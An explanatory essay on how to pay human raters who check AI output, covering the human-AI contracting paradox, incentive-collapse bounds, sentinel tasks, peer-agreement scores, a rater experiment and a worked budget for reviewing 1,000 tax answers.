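Raters often review an AI system's output and correct any errors. If the AI is rarely wrong, they can approve everything and nearly always be right. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

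Suppose careful raters fix 60% of the AI's errors and never spoil a correct answer. If the AI is wrong with probability p, reading raises accuracy by 0.6p. The bonus for each correct answer must then be at least $0.50 / (0.6p) to cover 50 cents of reading time.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 20% | $4.17 |
| 1% | $83 |
| 0.1% | $833 |

Raters collect this bonus on almost every answer, including those they didn't read, so the requester's average cost grows just as fast.

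Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result. Their raters choose an effort level, catch more errors with more effort, and never have to pay the requester. For a rater who cares only about average pay, under a rule that is linear in the number of correct answers, the expected payment for keeping effort above a given minimum is at least

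C / p

where C depends on that minimum. For any other rule that pays more for more correct answers, the bound is

μ⁻¹(C log(1/p))

where μ is the rater's utility from money and μ⁻¹ converts utility back into money. Both grow without limit as p approaches zero, but at very different speeds. Each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the first bound becomes ten times as large. For a rater who cares only about average pay, the second just increases by a fixed amount.

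The proof of the second bound assumes that a single payment rule must sustain effort at every error rate. A requester who changes the rule as the AI improves can do better. At a 1% error rate, the requester could pay about $165 for each batch of 100 answers that turns out to have no errors. A careful rater earns this for 67% of batches and a rater who never reads the answers earns it for 37%, so reading is only just worthwhile, and the average payment is only $1.10 per answer. But at a 0.1% error rate, each batch must have 1,000 answers. A rater would have to read for 33 hours to earn a single bonus, and a careful rater would still miss it a third of the time.

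The bounds also apply only to pay that depends on whether the final answer is correct, so they don't cover the $62.50 bet, which pays for finding flaws. If only 2% of answers were flawed, the requester would offer a ticket with a 2% chance of winning and raise the prize to about $510, and the average payment would still be about $1.50. But raters would win very rarely, and many might not believe that reading was worth their time.

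### Sentinel tasks

Yin and colleagues solve this problem by making errors more common. A sentinel task is an item in which the AI output is known to be wrong, included to reward raters who notice. Each task has a probability ρ of being a sentinel, and a rater who corrects one earns a bonus b. If effort e catches an error with probability q(e) and costs c(e), the rater chooses e to maximise

ρ μ(b) q(e) − c(e)

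The best level of effort is where a little more effort raises the expected reward and the cost by the same amount, so ρ μ(b) q′(e) = c′(e). The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this formula.

In their simplest example, q(e) = e, c(e) = e²/2 and μ(b) = b, so the rater chooses

e = ρb

Full effort costs a rater 50 cents, the same as reading a tax answer, but raters can now read less carefully at a lower cost. If one task in ten is a sentinel and catching its error earns a $6 bonus, raters choose an effort of 0.6 and catch 60% of errors. The average bonus is 0.10 × $6 × 0.6 = 36 cents per task. Under the same assumptions, getting this effort by paying for correct answers would require $60 per answer at a 1% error rate.

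Sentinels keep the cost of attention constant, but the cost of finding a real error rises as errors become rarer. At a 1% error rate, paying 36 cents per task comes to $60 for each real error that raters catch. At 0.01%, it comes to $6,000. A requester might reasonably decide that most errors aren't worth that much to catch. The Wharton article says a rational organisation may rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures. It also says that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail.

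The scheme also depends on raters not recognising the sentinels. A rater's effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. If planted errors look odd and raters think a normal-looking answer has only a 2% chance of being a sentinel, they choose an effort of 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 and catch 12% of real errors. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing genuine AI errors that people corrected in the past, since their style doesn't reveal that they are sentinels. But that pool contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it will have too few persuasive ones.

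In simulations using election survey and protein data, the scheme needed about 80% and 70% less money, respectively, than standard methods to estimate a quantity equally precisely. The simulated raters chose their effort by formula, so these savings depend on the formula being right. No experiment with human raters tested it.

Their raters also have to supply the correct output. If raters only had to say "flawed", they could collect every sentinel bonus by saying it about every answer. A requester who wants simple verdicts should therefore include equal numbers of known sound and known flawed answers, and pay the same for a correct verdict on either kind. A rater who always gives the same verdict then judges half of these answers correctly, and a careful rater judges 75% correctly.

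### Whether agreement-based pay collapses too

Yin and colleagues say in passing that their result also covers pay for agreeing with other raters. They assume the other raters are independent, and reason that such pay therefore depends only on whether the rater is correct and on randomness from the others.

That assumption fails if both raters see the same AI output. When neither reads it, they approve the same errors and agree every time, whereas two independent raters who were each right 80% of the time would agree on only 68% of sound-or-flawed verdicts. For plain matching, the conclusion still holds, and the problem is worse than the theorem suggests. Suppose the other rater catches 60% of errors. When the AI is wrong, a rater who doesn't read agrees with the other 40% of the time, and one who reads and also catches 60% of errors agrees 52% of the time. Reading therefore raises agreement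 by only 0.12p, a fifth of what it adds to accuracy, and the bonus at a 1% error rate must be $417, not $83. If the other rater catches fewer than half of the errors, reading makes agreement less likely.

The claim doesn't hold for rules that subtract chance agreement, such as Kong and colleagues' score. These rules don't meet the theorem's conditions because they can leave raters owing money and can sometimes lower their pay for a correct verdict. If 1% of tax answers are flawed, honest raters earn about 0.005 per answer before the multiplier, so a multiplier of $101 covers their reading time. The average payment is still only 50 cents, because raters who don't read earn nothing on average. But a single mismatch can cost a rater $101, so few people would take the job without a large flat fee.

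### Paying people to work independently

A requester might try to pay for effort more directly by rewarding raters who don't rely on the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested this with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's suggestion or solve it themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus another 3p if they solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they solved the image themselves and the AI had low confidence.

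The second group accepted the AI's suggestion only 13% of the time, compared with 51% in the first group. But 45% of the time, they chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer anyway, compared with 17% in the first group. Some said they did this for the bonus. The second group was no more accurate than the first (63%, compared with 64%).

The third group was right 65% of the time. With 60 people in each group, differences of about a point could easily be due to chance, although Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant, apparently because their weighting counts each person many times. The payments had a much clearer effect on behaviour than on accuracy. People learned to produce whatever sign of effort they were paid for, and a requester who paid for long reading times or detailed comments should expect the same.

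### Choosing a scheme for 1,000 tax answers

Suppose the requester has $3,000 to find the about 200 flawed answers in a set of 1,000. The specialist still charges $10 per check, and reading still costs raters 50 cents. The table shows the cost of making reading just worthwhile under each scheme.

| Scheme | Average pay to raters | Specialist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probability question, $250 prize, 10% checked | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
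| Choice between two bets, $62.50 prize, 10% checked | $1,750 | $1,000 | $2,750 |
| 100 golden questions added, $22 per correct verdict | $1,650 | $1,000 | $2,650 |
| Kong and colleagues' score, two raters per answer | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

To create the golden questions, the specialist checks 100 answers, finds about 80 sound and 20 flawed, and plants a plausible error in 30 of the sound ones. The requester can make later batches cheaper by reusing these questions until raters start to recognise them.

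Peer-based pay looks like a bargain. Two honest readings would catch 168 of the 200 flawed answers. But if the raters all judged by formatting instead, they would earn $2 per reading, so the bill would be $4,000, and they would flag only about 40 of the flawed answers. Without checks, the requester couldn't tell which had happened. A sensible procedure therefore starts with the specialist:

1. Draw 20 answers at random and ask the specialist to settle them, for $200. This shows whether checks are possible and gives a first, rough estimate of how many answers are flawed.
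2. If the specialist can settle nearly all of them, use the choice between two bets with random checks. Together with the pilot, this costs $2,950.
3. If flaws turn out to be rare, say under 2%, use golden questions with planted errors, because raters would hardly ever win a bet on a real one.
4. If the specialist can't settle some kinds of answer, separate those out and use peer-based pay for them. First calculate from old reports what raters could earn by reporting length, topic or formatting. If that is more than honest raters would earn, a flat fee is safer.
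5. Save the full probability question for a small number of answers where the exact figure matters, and give raters practice with items of known value first.

With the two bets, careful raters would flag 120 of the flawed answers and 80 sound ones. If the requester spent the whole $3,000 on the specialist instead, the specialist would check 300 answers and find about 60 flawed ones, without flagging any sound ones. The raters are worth paying if holding back 80 sound answers does less harm than letting another 60 flawed ones through.

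Each scheme has its own warning signs, and the requester can see most of them in data that the scheme already produces.

| Scheme | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks with bets | Raters bet on a flaw far less often than 20% of the time, while the specialist still finds as many flaws | Raters have stopped reading |
| Random checks with bets | Raters spend much less time on topics the specialist can't settle | They know which answers can't win a prize |
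| Golden questions | Raters catch planted errors more often than errors found by random checks | They recognise the planted ones |
| Peer-based pay | Agreement rises well above 76%, but accuracy on a few checked answers doesn't | Raters are reporting a shared feature |
| Bonus for independent work | Raters claim to have worked alone but submit the AI's answer | They are collecting the bonus without doing the work |

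Under every scheme except the first, the requester needs a few random checks to spot these problems, or at least to confirm them. Even a requester who pays by golden questions or peer agreement should therefore set aside some money for the specialist to do these checks, which needn't affect anyone's pay.
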